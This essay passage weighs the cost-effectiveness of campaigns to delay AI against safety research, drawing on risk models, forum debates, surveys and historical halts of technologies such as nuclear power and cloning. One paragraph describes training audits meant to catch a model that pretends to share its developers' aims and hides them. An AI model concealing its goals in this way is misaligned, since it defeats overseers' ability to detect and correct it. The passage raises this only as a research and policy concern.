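A less optimistic figure comes from *The benefit of intervening sooner*, a blog post on how much it helps to start a safety plan early. In its main example, the plan is to make some people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. They need at least 20 years, then go through ten stages of work that take two years each on average. The assumed chance of AI causing ruin is 5 percent each year. Starting the plan in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and starting in 10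 instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8.

Starting a year sooner therefore removes about 35 to 45 basis points. Delaying AI by a year would do about the same, because it also gives the plan an extra year. The benefit is small because the plan takes about 40 years and usually finishes too late. An extra year is generally worth the chance of ruin in the year the plan would otherwise have finished. The blog post assumes that ruin is certain without the plan, so a less pessimistic reader should expect an even smaller benefit.

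At 40 basis points a year, delay fails the test of 70 for someone who counts only living people and expects AI to end aging. It passes easily for someone who also counts future generations, or who counts only living people but doubts that AI will extend their lives much.

### The chance of success a campaign needs

A donor who has settled on a value for delay still needs to know the campaign's probability of success, which is p in the earlier formula C/(p × m × r). The following example is hypothetical.

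A $10 million campaign aims at a year's delay that would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the figures behind Gan's simulation. Success would remove 3,500 basis points, or 292 a month. At $100 million per basis point, the low end of the 0.01% Fund's range, the same $10 million spent on research would remove 0.1 basis points. The two are equal when

p = 0.1 / 3,500 = 1 in 35,000

If the risk starts at 5 percent and the same delay removes the same fraction of the cumulative hazard, the risk falls to about 1.9 percent. A successful campaign then reduces the risk by 313 basis points, and the campaign needs about a 1 in 3,100 chance of success.

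Research may cost much less than $100 million per basis point. In Cook and Corlouer's model, raising funders' total capital from $4 billion to $4.4 billion increases the probability that AGI goes well from 31.7 to 33.2 percent. That is about $2.7 million per basis point, though the spending covers influence over AI developers as well as research. The table shows how likely the campaign must be to succeed at different prices per basis point. Its last column uses the 40 basis points from *The benefit of intervening sooner*.

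| Price of a basis point through research | A year's delay cuts risk from 75 to 40% | From 5 to 1.9% | By 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 million | 1 in 950 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 11 |
| $10 million | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 40 |
| $100 million | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 400 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

The table overstates how much a higher estimate of AI risk favors delay over research. Someone who lowers their estimate of the total risk should usually expect research to remove fewer basis points too. If research and delay each remove a fixed fraction of the risk, and the risk falls to a tenth, the price of removing a basis point through research rises by about the same factor as the benefit of delay falls, so the campaign's required chance of success hardly changes. A donor who moves from the first column to the second but stays on the same row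 therefore has to explain why research is still as cheap.

A deeper problem with the 1 in 35,000 figure is that it values a year's delay at 3,500 × $100 million, or $350 billion of research grants, although the whole field of AI safety may spend less than $1 billion a year. If delay reduces risk by giving safety researchers another year, their research must be very productive, and grants should cost far less than $100 million per basis point. The square-root rule takes this into account, and under that rule the required chance was 1 in 40.

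The much lower requirement, a chance of 1 in 35,000, could still be right, but only if delay brings benefits that grants can't easily buy. Grants can't speed up a study that takes a year, or produce experienced researchers at once. A pause might also lead leading companies to use their own computing power for safety, or let governments agree on rules. A donor who expects delay to help only by giving today's researchers more time would need a chance closer to 1 in 40.

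Society's cost per basis point of risk removed doesn't depend on p, because the loss and the reduction in risk both occur only if the delay happens. A one-year delay costs society $1.55 trillion, which is about $440 million per basis point in the most dangerous case and $5 billion when the risk starts at 5 percent. If the delay removes only 40 basis points, each costs $39 billion, which is less than the $65 billion that a basis point is worth to the American government. These figures exclude customers' losses and the deaths of people waiting for the technology.

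### Splitting one budget

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. Influence means control over how AI develops, through anything from personal connections with developers to new laws. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

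In most of the cases Cook and Corlouer examine, research and influence each get roughly half the money, because each is worth less without the other. A solution to alignment is of little use if no developer adopts it, and influence over developers helps less if nobody knows how to make AI safe. When they instead assume that one can fully replace the other, nearly all the money goes to research because it is cheaper. The even split therefore results mostly from their assumption about how well one substitutes for the other, and they urge readers to try different inputs.

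The model is only indirect evidence about delay, since the date when AGI arrives is an input that influence doesn't change. In the model, the price of influence rises sharply after 2030 as competition grows, which is a reason to buy it early. Companies now invest more than $700 billion a year, so the price may already have risen.

The funder should also spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer recommend spending between 5 and 35 percent of the available capital each year, with the highest rate if AGI is likely by 2030 and hard to make safe.

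### When a campaign backfires

The break-even figures assume that an unsuccessful campaign does nothing. It might instead do harm, for example by provoking a backlash that makes later safety rules harder to pass. Even a successful one might drive development to a less careful country. Suppose that the campaign has a chance b of raising the risk by H basis points. If success removes G basis points, the expected effect is

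p × G − b × H

Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1 percent chance of winning the year's delay and a 5 percent chance of raising the risk by one percentage point. If success would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the campaign lowers the risk by 35 − 5 = 30 basis points on average, and each basis point costs about $330,000. If success would cut the risk from 5 to 1.9 percent, the campaign raises the risk by 5 − 3.1 = 1.9 basis points on average.

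That reversal depends on a backfire doing equal harm in both cases. If the harm shrank in proportion to the total risk, the campaign would still be beneficial, at nearly $4 million per basis point.

The risk of backfire matters most for campaigns that are unlikely to succeed. A campaign with a 1 in 35,000 chance of success almost always fails, so the effects of failure matter as much as the benefits of success. If the average failure raised the risk by even 0.1 basis points, the whole expected benefit would disappear. Failed campaigns can also do good by drawing attention to a danger or preparing the ground for a later law. Nobody can measure effects this small, so a donor has little reason to trust a calculation that justifies a campaign by a chance of success of one in many thousands. At a 1 in 40 chance, the expected gain in the most dangerous case is almost 90 basis points, and a backfire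 would have to be likely or severe to cancel it. The results of recent campaigns to slow AI give some indication of whether such a chance is realistic.

Estimates for research grants need the same correction for possible harm. Safety work sometimes makes AI more capable, and a company that feels safer may move faster, as the companies in Gan's model do. A donor who subtracts possible harm only from the campaign's estimate will be biased toward the grant.

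## Judgements of researchers, forecasters and donors

The chance of success that a campaign to slow technology needs depends on how much risk a year of delay removes. Nobody has measured this, but some people who work on AI risk have published guesses. They have also argued about how much risk they would accept to get advanced AI a year sooner, and their answers range from 0.002 to 1 percentage point.

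### How much risk extra time removes

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations, A to E, each with less political will and less lead time for safety work than the one before. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

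The gap in risk between Plan A and Plan E is 6,800 basis points. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance of Plan A by one in 10,000 at the expense of Plan E, it would reduce risk at a cost of about $15 million per basis point. A real campaign might instead make Plan A more likely at the expense of one of the plans in between. That would remove less risk, so each basis point would cost more.

Time accounts for only part of the gap, because people also try much harder under Plan A. In Bostrom's model, which counts only people now alive, the best delay depends heavily on how much of the gap is due to time and how much to effort. If time alone cut the risk from 75 to 7 percent over ten years, the risk would fall by 21 percent a year and the best delay would be nearly nine years. If greater effort instead cut the risk to 23 percent immediately, and ten years of research then brought it down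 to 7, the best delay would be about two and a half years. The formula in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which counts humanity's whole future, gives a best delay of more than 20 years in both cases.

Greenblatt's figures also imply less benefit from the first year than the AI Futures Project's do. Even if time accounts for the whole reduction in risk, a steady decline would bring the risk from 75 to 59 percent after a year. In the AI Futures Project's figures, as Gan uses them, a year's pause cuts it to 40 percent.

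### How much risk a year of speed is worth

In *Winning the power to lose*, Katja Grace (2025) argues that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a good future and from staying alive. In the comments, Matthew Barnett, who leans toward faster AI development, replies that people also disagree about values, including how bad it would be to delay life-saving medical technology.

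Another commenter, Logan Riggs, would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk by at least one percentage point, to make up for the people who die during that year. Michael Dickens, a donor who favors a pause, points out that this reasoning gives no weight to people not yet born. Barnett answers that those people are only potential, and that anyone who counts future beings should perhaps count future AIs too.

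Greenblatt would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year of delay. The commenter habryka found this very aggressive and doubted that any government would knowingly make such a trade, and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01 points.

Part of this disagreement was a misunderstanding. Greenblatt was imagining that the United States had already delayed AI for safety, and that each year brought roughly a 1 percent chance of a shock that left AI under less careful control, which would make waiting itself dangerous. If the only harm from waiting is that people die in the meantime, Greenblatt's figure drops to 0.002 points. habryka agreed that 0.1 made sense once the shocks were included.

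| View | Risk accepted for a year's speed | Delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Riggs, counting only living people | 100 basis points | 1 year |
| Greenblatt, including outside shocks | 10 basis points | 10 years |
| habryka's guess at what society would accept | 1 basis point | 100 years |
| Greenblatt, without outside shocks | 0.2 basis points | 500 years |

Even the last row is far below the 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

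Barnett thinks ordinary moral views are closer to the first row. Societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, and they run up debts and have fewer children, which suggests they care mostly about people already alive. Greenblatt replies that societies also spend little on stopping aging, and care more about deaths among the young. About 0.25 percent of Americans in their thirties die each year, and halving that to allow for people's concern for children gives roughly 0.1 percent. Barnett counters that much ordinary medical research already targets the diseases of old age, and Greenblatt partly concedes this. Spending patterns are weak evidence, since nobody has offered voters this choice.

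In another discussion, habryka objects that a society that kept accepting a 1 percent risk to move a year faster would probably destroy itself within a century. One reply is that the choice arises only once, because there would be no more gambles of this kind after a successful AI. The trade therefore looks much less dangerous to someone who expects AI to end the time of perils than to someone who expects a series of equally risky technologies.

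Disagreement about facts may matter more than disagreement about values. Greenblatt thinks that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, because far more safety work would get done. If the risk started at 10 percent, a five-year pause that halved it would remove an average of one percentage point a year, enough to satisfy Riggs. Barnett doubts that even a long delay would remove more than a tiny amount. The 0.4 percentage points a year from *The benefit of intervening sooner* would be enough for Greenblatt and habryka but not for Riggs.

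These judgements conflict most sharply with Bostrom's threshold of about 97 percent risk, below which launching AI immediately is better than never launching it. Greenblatt guesses that ordinary people who counted only the living would wait indefinitely once AI was expected to kill between 5 and 20 percent of humanity, assuming delay couldn't make it safer. Häggström's doubts about public consent also conflict with Bostrom's threshold.

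People in national security may already think the risk from AI is too high. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61 percent of respondents put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership. This suggests some support for slowing down, even among people who worry about rivals.

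### What AI researchers want

The largest survey on the subject comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
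|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the usual worry that a slowdown would hold back careful developers while reckless ones carried on. Even so, only 35 percent wanted slower progress, and 39 percent wanted it faster.

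Safety research was much more popular, with about 70 percent saying society should give it higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. But Grace and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between safety research and delay, or to say what they would give up for either. AI researchers also have a personal stake, since they might lose work in a slowdown and gain grants from more safety research.

Their support for alignment work in particular was less clear. Fifty-four percent thought it was at least a very important problem that advanced AI might deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. But respondents did not generally think this problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

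Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, but Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the topic in advance, and found no sign of a large bias in who responded. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners probably didn't dominate the sample. But the survey is three years old, and AI has since advanced faster than most respondents expected.

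Small changes in the wording of survey questions had large effects on the answers. Respondents asked for the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The risk removed by a year of delay is at least as hard to estimate, which is a reason to distrust any precise figure for it.

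The estimates depend even more on who answers. The researchers gave a median chance of 5 percent that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent on a similar question among people attending a Harvard event on AI risk. That figure is probably so high in large part because the audience had chosen to come. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who considered only extinction by 2100, gave 0.38 percent.

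Such differences hardly change the ranking of research and delay if each removes a fixed fraction of the risk. Bias about which option removes the larger fraction would matter a great deal, but surveys rarely cover that comparison.

### Why later is not always better

Delay also changes the kind of world in which advanced AI arrives. A rough analysis from 2026 compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Many people in AI safety concentrate on the earliest date because so few others would have time to help. The analysis adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good:

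benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Its two estimators value that future by the chance that it comes close to the best one possible, which requires avoiding four kinds of failure. One of them gives these chances of success, assuming that no takeover happens:

| Requirement | AI research automated in 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
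| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and combine their views fairly | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The second estimator is far more pessimistic, giving 4.4, 6.8 and 4.3 percent, but also rates 2035 the best of the three. Both say many of their inputs are guesses.

An early arrival is worse mainly because the transition would probably be faster. Institutions would have less warning, and a small group might use AI to seize power. If the United States dominates AI, the first estimator puts the chance of such a coup there at 22 percent for an arrival in 2027 and 7 percent for one in 2045. But by 2045 China is more likely to lead, which both estimators consider worse for the future, and the world would have spent longer exposed to engineered pandemics and war.

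These figures suggest that some delay could be valuable even if it didn't reduce takeover risk. Suppose the risk is 40 percent whenever AI arrives. On the first estimator's numbers, delaying AI from 2027 to 2035 would be worth as much as cutting the risk to about 22 percent. Delaying it to 2045 would be worse than not delaying it.

But the analysis compares worlds in which AI arrives at different times for any reason, including that it is hard to build. Given the hardware overhang, a law that held back an easy technology might not make the transition any slower. A campaign that wins a legal delay until 2035 would therefore probably bring less benefit than the analysis suggests.

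According to the analysis, experienced people who can start immediately should probably plan for an early arrival, because they may be able to reduce takeover risk much more in that case. Funders should instead plan for a date closer to 2035, since new organizations need time to grow before they can use large sums well. By then, donors might also be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research, which would be far easier to scale up than hiring people.

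### Advocacy or technical work

Dickens, the donor who replied to Riggs, spent three months reviewing AI safety work for the research organization Rethink Priorities. The review covers 77 organizations. Its top recommendations for reducing existential risk are to talk to policymakers about the danger and to write legislation. (Two others concern how AI will affect animals.)

The main reason is that advocacy is neglected. Rethink Priorities' summary of the review estimates that work on getting safety measures adopted receives less than 10 percent as much funding as research. Another estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, is that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Dickens has suggested that cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to existing funding. If so, and if the two kinds of work are otherwise equally promising, the next dollar would do more than ten times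 as much good in advocacy as in research.

Dickens didn't test that condition. He chose to focus on advocacy before the detailed review, and doubted that he would have recommended any alignment projects if he had studied them. He also has no background in policy and made no serious attempt to add up the funding himself. So the review is more useful to a donor who has already chosen advocacy than to one deciding between advocacy and research.

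Dickens answers several objections to slowing AI. One is that AI could protect humanity from other dangers. He replies that most people who study existential risk think AI is 10 to 100 times more dangerous than everything else combined. He is more concerned that efforts to slow AI could fail politically or backfire, but he thinks nobody is close to solving alignment, whereas regulation has public support. His research found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He is troubled that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default.

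Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US for 2025. The group organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns and employs a lobbyist. He puts the risk of doom at around 50 percent and doubts that any plan will reduce it much. He doesn't expect a pause either, but he considers campaigning for one the least bad option, and admits he has no strong argument for this. His donation is based on a ranking of the options and doesn't include an estimate of a campaign's chance of success, which a comparison per dollar would require.

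Others in the field share the preference for advocacy. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a private summit. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. These answers help a donor decide where the next dollar should go, but the group was small and had much in common. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their similar views and then given them influential memos to read before reporting where they agreed.

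Some supporters of technical work think that AI can be made reasonably safe without a complete solution to alignment. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan to audit a model repeatedly during training. If researchers found warning signs, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why the problem seemed intractable. This research could reduce risk without slowing AI development, and its failures could strengthen the case for slowing it. The plan depends on audits being able to catch a model that can hide its aims, and on the company being willing to act on bad results while its rivals continue development.

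*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* makes an earlier case for working within the industry. It recommends alignment research, safety standards and monitoring, better information security, and successful AI projects run by careful people. Running such projects is controversial because it may speed up the AI race. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable believes the work lowers existential risk on balance, but sees about a 25 percent chance that it is doing immense harm.

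Greenblatt's estimates suggest that ten years of internationally coordinated safety work would be extremely valuable, yet Greenblatt advises concentrating on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The likelihood of each plan matters as well as its risk. Modest improvements inside companies could therefore be a better investment for a donor than a small chance of a long international delay, but only if money can buy those improvements. Attendees at the February summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than funds.

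## The historical record of stopped and slowed technologies

A campaign to delay a technology can only work if people can hold it back. Governments or scientists have stopped several technologies, at very different costs, though many writers have doubted that people can hold a technology back for long.

### The claim that technology can only be delayed

Von Neumann, who warned in 1955 against trying to separate dangerous techniques from useful ones, had other reasons to expect bans to fail. Dangerous techniques often have military uses, so a country gains by breaking a ban that others obey. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, which no authority could provide unless the world had already solved its international problems. He also thought prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

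Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a more general version, the "technological completion conjecture": as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that even if nobody funds a particular line of research, progress elsewhere will in time make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

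Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to build, or people might be able to build it but never do so. A permanent halt requires the second.

No historical case can refute a claim about what will happen eventually. But the conjecture has no date attached, and having a capability doesn't mean using it. In one example from Binder's timing model, the best wait before launching a superintelligent AI was about 39 years. A halt that long could achieve everything a donor wanted even if the conjecture is true.

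### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it would create new diseases. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in July 1974 asking colleagues to stop until an international conference could assess the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which involved animal tumor viruses or made bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs.

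The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months, and Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and had relaxed most of them by the early 1980s. In the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the whole episode set the field back by two or three years at most.

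The campaign cost very little money and mainly took the time of scientists and officials. Fredrickson estimated that the issue took up at least half of his working time from 1976 to 1978. The pause probably prevented no disaster, since Berg reports that scientists have done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Nobody could have known that in 1974, and the strict rules made it harder to find out because they restricted the experiments that would have measured the danger.

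Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later disputes. In 1974 the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves, before companies had much money at stake or opponents had organized. The government also paid for most of the work, so it could easily enforce limits by cutting funding. When one researcher used the technique on two patients without permission in 1980, he lost NIH funding.

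Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could carry on. It ended in December 2017, when officials began to review risky projects one at a time.

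President Trump ordered new restrictions in May 2025. Reason (2025) reported that the administration missed its own deadline for writing them, though a former adviser saw no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules applied to a list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what an experiment could lead to.

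A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes some of the drawbacks of new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of research, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for five years. Forty projects that it suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

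Stopping tuberculosis research is unlikely to remove much existential risk. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. In Clancy's model of biological risk, slowing only the most dangerous research can make sense even when slowing science in general does not. But officials would have to identify the most dangerous research, and they may do that badly under this policy.

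### Two technologies that nobody has used

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States has never passed a federal ban, although some states have, and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. Almost thirty years after Dolly, there is no credible evidence that a cloned child has been born.

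Society has given up little by halting human reproductive cloning, because people who want children have other options, including fertility treatment and adoption. The halt has also stopped only one use of the technology. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so the capability has come closer even though the ban has held, roughly as Bostrom's conjecture would lead one to expect.

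Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without any natural check. They thought building one was at least a decade away and asked scientists not to try. Some of the 38 had previously worked toward that goal.

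The American policy of 2026 also bars federal funding for mirror life. 虎嗅网 notes that no government has yet outlawed the research, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now. Society has lost very little by holding back so far, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without building a living organism.

A campaign like this could be cheap for the amount of risk it removes. Suppose, using invented figures, that mirror bacteria pose an existential risk of 10 basis points and that a $10 million campaign removes a tenth of it. The campaign would cost $10 million per basis point, a tenth of the lowest price that the proposed 0.01% Fund expected to pay. But even removing all 10 basis points would leave most existential risk in place.

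### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest case of governments slowing a technology after companies had invested heavily in it. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares nuclear power in four countries. The group examined it because a country that turns down a profitable technology might also turn down a dangerous form of AI.

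Local protesters in California defeated a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in the early 1960s, and similar groups grew into a national movement. The movement never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, companies didn't begin any reactor that they later finished.

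Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last plants in 2023. These decisions applied only within each country, and France came to generate about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

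To estimate what the United States gave up, AI Impacts supposes that cheaper nuclear plants replace a fifth of the country's electricity generation. Each year, replacing coal would save Americans $16 billion in direct costs, avoid $30 billion in climate damage and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution. With each life valued at $10 million, the benefits total nearly $250 billion a year. Replacing natural gas instead would bring benefits of about $40 billion a year. Both totals assume that American companies could build reactors about as cheaply as South Korean ones.

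The German estimate is firmer because it concerns plants that already existed. Closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion a year. With lives valued at $10 million each, the costs were about 70 times the benefits.

Campaigners spent far less than this. A few local groups could delay a project worth billions, so we can learn almost nothing about a campaign's cost to society from its cost to funders. The campaigns may have done some good by limiting the spread of nuclear materials and skills, but that can't explain why countries that already had nuclear weapons stopped building nuclear plants.

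### Tests of solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by releasing tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts examined this idea in a 2023 study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation*, and estimated the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it, and AI Impacts found that opponents had blocked both attempts since 2010 to test it outdoors.

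Opposition to geoengineering first showed in scientists' reluctance to publish on it. Until 2006, only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, so government funders rarely supported it. When researchers proposed a test, environmental groups campaigned against it, sometimes together with indigenous groups.

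Some people oppose small geoengineering tests partly because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but researchers need such tests to find out whether it is. The rules on recombinant DNA similarly restricted experiments that would have helped researchers assess its risks. A halt that also stops safety research gives up the main benefit of delay, at least in models where waiting helps only because people learn.

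The halt has probably done little harm so far, because geoengineering would take effect within months or years and most of the damage from climate change is still to come. The estimated benefit of trillions of dollars also depends on the method working without serious side effects, such as shifts in rainfall. Opposition may be weakening, since in 2025 a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments.

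### What made some halts cheap

| Technology | Possible developers | Profit at stake | How visible the work is | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Specialist laboratories | Little at the time | Grants and publications | Other experiments |
| Gain-of-function research | Specialist laboratories | Little | Easy to see if the government pays | Safer studies of the same diseases |
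| Human cloning | A few clinics and laboratories | Little | An attempt could stay secret for a while | Fertility treatment, adoption |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Little | Large projects by known specialists | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
| Nuclear power | Utilities in many countries | Large | Impossible to hide | Coal, gas, later wind and solar |
| Solar geoengineering | A few large countries | Small for any one developer | Hard to hide on a large scale | Cutting emissions, sea walls |

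The cheapest technologies to halt had few developers, and those developers expected little profit. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts says it is most unsure about who would have profited from the technologies in its cases. One case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved thousands of lives. But Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from that month, so their restraint doesn't show that a company would give up a large profit.

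A ban works only if someone would notice a violation. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest bioweapons program in history. A nuclear power plant is much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory.

A technology is easier to stop when it has a close substitute, but stopping it can still leave society worse off. Governments could give up nuclear power without blackouts because they had coal, but coal smoke killed people. Regulators had little reason to weigh those deaths, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely for blocking something useful. AI Impacts thinks this imbalance helps explain why regulators can hold back technologies worth billions.

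Social norms can be stronger than the law. A drug company that infected volunteers in violation of medical ethics would risk far more than a fine, since doctors might refuse to work with it. A small number of respected scientists often set these norms, as Crutzen's influence suggests. A donor might therefore achieve more by persuading a few dozen experts than by persuading millions of voters, provided the technology is still new.

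### Before and after the money arrives

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that all these campaigns face. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

Acting early risks guarding against a harm that never comes, as happened with recombinant DNA, but nuclear power shows that acting late has drawbacks too. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives another reason to act early. Inventing something new takes skilled people, capital, the rule of law and some prospect of profit, while copying it takes much less. Rules that prevent an invention are therefore much easier to enforce than rules that stop it from spreading.

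Suppose 20 new technologies look dangerous and only one really is. An early campaign costs $1 million per technology. If donors wait until the danger is obvious, they need to campaign against only the dangerous one, but that campaign costs $100 million. A donor would therefore save $80 million by campaigning against all 20 at the start. But society would lose some of the benefits of the 19 harmless technologies. If each is worth $1 billion a year and the campaigns delay them all by two years, that loss is $38 billion.

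With these invented figures, early action is better only if the one dangerous technology is very dangerous, or if the early halts are short and easy to reverse. The 1974 pause had a conference planned for its end, which helped keep it short. The guidelines that followed had no clear revision procedure, and Walters thinks this may have caused more trouble than their initial strictness.

Collingridge recommended developing technologies in small, flexible steps, so that people could learn from mistakes while the damage was still small. This approach suits nuclear reactors better than mirror bacteria, because the first mistake with mirror bacteria could be too severe to recover from.

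### Whether progress catches up after a pause

The hardware overhang discussed earlier could undo much of the effect of a pause in AI. In the extreme case, progress would speed up after the pause until AI reached the level it would have reached anyway, leaving society less time to adjust.

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023). He found no good example in which an outside event stopped progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then sped up until it returned to the old trend.

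The land speed record was the closest example of an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines by then, and once drivers could put them in cars, records fell rapidly for two years. Even then, speeds didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stalled again. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger accepts that the American navy between the world wars might be a partial case, though other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

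Heninger suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Temporary bans tend to last because, when they are due to expire, the coalition that won them is still there and the industry is weaker. In January 2012, for example, influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on some gain-of-function work, and it lasted a year. Investors and talented students also leave a field that may have no future. If the paused technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, as AI does for chips, those inputs will also improve more slowly.

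Nuclear power fits this account. Building fewer plants meant learning less about how to build them cheaply, so the technology stagnated. Even its advocates expect better regulation to cut construction costs only about tenfold. If the price trend of the 1960s had continued unseen during the slowdown, better regulation would suddenly make plants about a million times cheaper.

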